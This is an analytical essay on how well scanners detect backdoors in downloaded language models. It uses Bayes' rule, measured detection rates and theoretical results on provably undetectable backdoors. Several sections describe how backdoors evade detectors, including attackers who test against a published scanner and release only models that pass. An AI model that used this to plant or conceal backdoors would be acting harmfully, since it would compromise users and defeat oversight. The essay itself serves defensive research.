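Suppose a company has downloaded a model and thinks there is a 5% chance that it has a backdoor. The company runs the Microsoft scanner, which raises no alarm. As before, $\pi$ is the initial probability, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has a backdoor after all is

$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{no alarm})=\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

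Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 87.8% of their fixed-output models and flagged none of the clean ones. Out of 10,000 models like the company's, 500 would have backdoors. At those rates, the scanner would miss 61 of the 500 and pass all 9,500 clean models, so about 0.6% of the models that pass (61 of 9,561) would have a backdoor.

The false-alarm rate matters a lot for interpreting an alarm, but it has little effect on the chance that a model has a backdoor when the scan finds nothing. Even a false-alarm rate of 21%, the highest compatible with the 13 clean models, would only raise that chance to 0.8%. The detection rate matters more, because 36 detections in 41 backdoored models mean the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 74% to 95%. That chance would be 1.3% at a detection rate of 74% and 0.3% at 95%.

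The starting probability is a guess too. If the company had started at 30%, perhaps because it knew nothing about the uploader, the same clean scan would lower the probability to only 5%.

All of this assumes that any backdoor resembles those in the 41 test models, which each had one trigger and one target. If the trigger is a topic or a writing style, the scanner presumably detects nothing. Then $d=0$, and the probability of a backdoor stays at 5%.

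### The mix of attacks

The company doesn't know which kind of backdoor to expect. Suppose that a share $v$ of the backdoors that attackers plant are of a kind the scanner covers, and that it detects 87.8% of those and none of the others. The overall detection rate is then $0.878v$, and a clean scan changes the 5% as follows:

| Backdoors of a kind the scanner covers | Probability of a backdoor after a clean scan | Share of the missed backdoors that are of other kinds |
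|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 48% |
| 50% | 2.9% | 89% |
| 10% | 4.6% | 99% |
| 0% | 5.0% | 100% |

Nobody has measured $v$, because there are no confirmed attacks to count and research collections contain whatever their designers chose to build. ToxScreen has five kinds of trigger: a single token, a fixed phrase, a group of related phrases, a rewriting of the prompt in Gen-Z slang, and the mention of a particular person. If attackers used all five equally often and the scanner covered only the first two, a clean scan would leave the probability at 3.3%. But Hughes and colleagues picked those five for variety, not to match what attackers do.

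Improving a scanner on attacks it already covers soon brings little benefit, as the last column of the table shows. If $v$ is 50%, raising the detection rate from 87.8% to 100% lowers the probability of a backdoor only from 2.9% to 2.6%. Keeping the old rate but extending it to half of the missing kinds lowers the probability to 1.8%. For the same reason, a second scanner that also looks for fixed strings adds less than one that works differently.

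### Why no scanner covers everything

Collecting more clean inputs won't close the gap. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, ask whether a detector could work against every possible attack. They make its job easier by giving it the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean data, but they tell it nothing about the attack. To keep the error rate at or below $\alpha$, the training set must contain at least

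$$N\ge\frac{\log2\alpha}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{(\log2\alpha)^2}{4}+(\beta|\mathcal X|-1)\log\frac1{2\alpha}}$$

examples. Here $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of different examples that could exist, and $\beta$ limits how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap. (A larger training set helps because it gives the detector more evidence.)

For texts of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, $|\mathcal X|$ is about $10^{45}$. With $\beta=0.1$ and an error rate of 5%, $N$ has to be at least $1.6\times10^{22}$, far more than any real dataset. The formula doesn't include the number of additional clean inputs the defender holds, so increasing that number from eight to eight million wouldn't change the required $N$.

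This is a worst-case result. For every detector, some combination of clean data and attack defeats it, but that combination may be bizarre, and real text and real attackers are much less varied than the theorem allows. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific scenarios, but they conclude that any detector that works must rely on an assumption about the attacker, even if its designers don't state it.

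### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows which detectors people use will prefer a backdoor that those detectors miss, so $v$ may fall as a scanner becomes popular. Attackers can also run a published scanner and release only models that pass. A clean scan is then no evidence against a backdoor from an attacker who does this. If half of all backdoors came from such attackers and the scanner covered all the rest, the 50% row of the table would apply.

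Attention patterns are a product of training, so whoever trains the model can alter them. Lyu and colleagues warn in their conclusion that AttenTD may be vulnerable to an attacker who knows the algorithm, but they didn't test this. The MM-BD and BAIT papers do report building models that evaded their own detectors, though doing so had considerable drawbacks.

The ghost backdoors in ToxScreen varied widely in how often they worked, even for a single target behaviour. Backdoors for a negative tone worked on 79% to 93% of triggered prompts in the two smallest models, but in the 7-billion-parameter model one worked on 67% and another on only 4%. The most successful backdoor against refusal worked on 28%.

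The damaged 8-billion-parameter models scored 23% and 25% on two multiple-choice benchmarks where guessing gives about 25%, while the matched clean models scored about 55% and 78%. This is weak evidence that larger models resist such training, because Hughes and colleagues used settings that suited the smaller models, and an attacker could try different settings.

They also don't report running any detector on the ghost models. Ghost training might defeat a detector that looks only at clean inputs. But where the backdoor survived, the model still reacted strongly to its trigger, so a defender who inserted the trigger would notice.

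### What "undetectable" means

Some backdoors provably can't be found by any efficient detector. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, compare an honest training procedure, which produces a classifier $h$, with an attacker's procedure, which produces a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change the classification of any input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every detector $D$ that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size), the difference

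$$\bigl|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\bigr|$$

is negligible. The first probability is the detection rate $d$ and the second is the false-alarm rate $f$. When the two are equal, Bayes' rule returns the initial probability, so the company's 5% stays at 5% whatever the scan reports.

Two later papers extend the result to other models. They are Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, and Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. The models and assumptions are:

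| Year | Models covered | Defender's access | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | any classifier | answers only | one-way functions exist |
| 2022 | random Fourier features | weights and training data | certain lattice problems are hard |
| 2022 | random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | weights and training data | the planted clique problem is hard |
| 2024 | neural networks obfuscated before release | weights | one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
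| 2024 | language models obfuscated before release | weights | the same, plus a way to hide messages in ordinary text |
| 2026 | deep feedforward networks under three constraints | weights | none for hiding the backdoor |

One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Lattice problems ask for short vectors in high-dimensional grids, and the planted clique problem asks for a hidden, fully connected group in a large random network. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Cryptographers consider these assumptions plausible, so the main reasons to doubt that the results apply to an ordinary transformer are in the second and third columns.

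The first result covers any classifier, but only for a defender who can't look inside it. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide that backdoor from someone who reads the weights. A defender with the weights might therefore still detect that something is wrong with the model, but trigger inversion would fail because they couldn't efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor.

The other two results from 2022 do hide the backdoor from someone who has the weights, but they cover only networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. A transformer has many layers, and training changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call this work a proof of concept and leave open whether these backdoors could survive further training. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in the version for random Fourier features, even someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that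 work better than the attacker's, so the backdoor gives the attacker no power that others lack.

Kalavasis and colleagues cover deep networks and language models by assuming that honest developers also obfuscate their models. Companies might want to do this to protect trade secrets, but the weights in public repositories are not obfuscated in this sense, and a cautious buyer could refuse an obfuscated model. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

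The 2026 result is stronger in that it holds even against a detector with unlimited computing power. The honest and backdoored models come from nearly the same distribution, so $d-f$ can't exceed a small number $\epsilon$, which shrinks as the first layer compresses its input more. If $\epsilon$ were 0.1, a scanner with no false alarms could detect at most 10% of the backdoored models, and a clean scan would lower the company's 5% chance of a backdoor only to about 4.5%.

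However, the first layer must be a fixed random matrix, whereas a language model's first layer is a trained table of token vectors. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The backdoor is also unusual because it lets the attacker find different inputs with almost the same output, rather than making the model print a chosen sentence.

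These proofs all show that a skilled attacker can hide a backdoor in certain models. They don't show that every planted backdoor is hidden. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that most backdoors planted by poisoning training data would not meet their definition, and researchers used data poisoning to make most of the language models in the detection tests.

### Catching the trigger in use

A defender who can't judge the model might still recognise a triggered input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game over a class of functions with two possible outputs:

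1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$, but may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and has to say which.

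With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\Bigl(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\text{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\Bigr)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. It measures how flexible the class is.

The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, predicts the given input's label from those labels alone, and repeats this many times with new samples. If most predictions differ from the suspect function's output, the defender rejects the input. This works because backdoored behaviour is rare, so most samples contain none of it. For a class of functions with a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs and limits the error to about 1.5%.

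This version of the strategy takes exponential time. Whether an efficient defence exists depends on the class of functions. One exists if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to run the tree once and check the depth of the leaf it reaches. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

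Nobody has shown where trained transformers fall between these extremes. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits, though it could produce networks that are hard to read in a looser sense. Functional attribution did detect the one obfuscated language-model backdoor in its tests. Christiano and colleagues also suggest that access to the training process might make detection easier, but someone who has only downloaded the weights lacks that access.

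The positive results also assume the trigger is chosen at random. Real attackers choose their own triggers, and in this game that lets them make defence impossible. So the theory doesn't guarantee the company a working defence, though the 2022 results don't prove that one is impossible either.

### Removing a backdoor that nobody has found

Washing one's hands removes germs without any need to see them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this comparison for a defence that removes backdoors without detecting them. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and has the program compute

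$$(x+u)+(y-u)$$

in three steps. All three are correct about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$), so repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the majority answer makes errors rare. An attacker who had corrupted the answer for one particular pair $x$ and $y$ would gain almost nothing, because the program almost never receives that pair.

The 2024 paper proves similar results for classifiers when the *true* labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a family of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The defender can check every assumption the proofs make about the suspect model, and needs only the model's answers. There is no obvious way to do the same with language, because a question like "Is this review positive?" doesn't break down into questions about random reviews whose answers combine into the correct answer.

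Hughes and colleagues tried the cruder method of removing parts of the model. Removing half of the attention heads reduced the average success rate of backdoors that suppress refusal from about 21% to 10%, but the models lost about a quarter of their score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For backdoors that produce a negative tone, removing half of the heads or layers reduced the success rate from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss on MMLU. Removing 90% raised the rate to between 61% and 81%. At that point the models scored at about chance level on MMLU, so the rise may partly reflect how the judge rated incoherent text.

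### What a scan report should state

A company that receives the verdict "no backdoor found" can't work out a probability from it. It needs to know which trigger types the scan covered, which candidates it tried, which clean inputs it used, which target behaviours it scored, and how often the method errs on comparable models. Here is what that information would look like for three of the methods:

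| | AttenTD | Microsoft scanner | Token look-up in ToxScreen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger types | neutral words and short phrases | fixed strings that the model leaks | single tokens at a known position |
| Candidates | 5,486 words, and phrases made from the best five | pieces of text from 510 attempts at leakage, with a final test of the best ten | about 24,000 tokens |
| Clean inputs | 80 film-review sentences | 27 questions, or 20 coding tasks | about 150 prompts |
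| Target behaviours | a wrong sentiment label | near-identical answers, or insecure code | one behaviour named in advance |
| Errors in tests | 3% to 6% of models, with triggers much like the words on the list | missed 5 of 41 fixed-output models and flagged 0 of 13 clean ones | trigger not ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, though always in the pool |

Reports most often lack the information in the last row. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all defences are tested only on backdoored models, which leaves the false-alarm rate unknown. Error rates also need to come from comparable models. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, so a company that scans a 70-billion-parameter model with their method has no measured error rate to use in Bayes' rule.

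The company could measure a detection rate itself by planting harmless backdoors in copies of the suspect model and scanning them. If the scanner found all 20 of 20 planted backdoors, its detection rate for backdoors of that kind would be at least 86%, at 95% confidence. The copies should include different kinds of trigger, trained in different ways, because 20 copies with the same fixed string would leave $v$ as uncertain as before.
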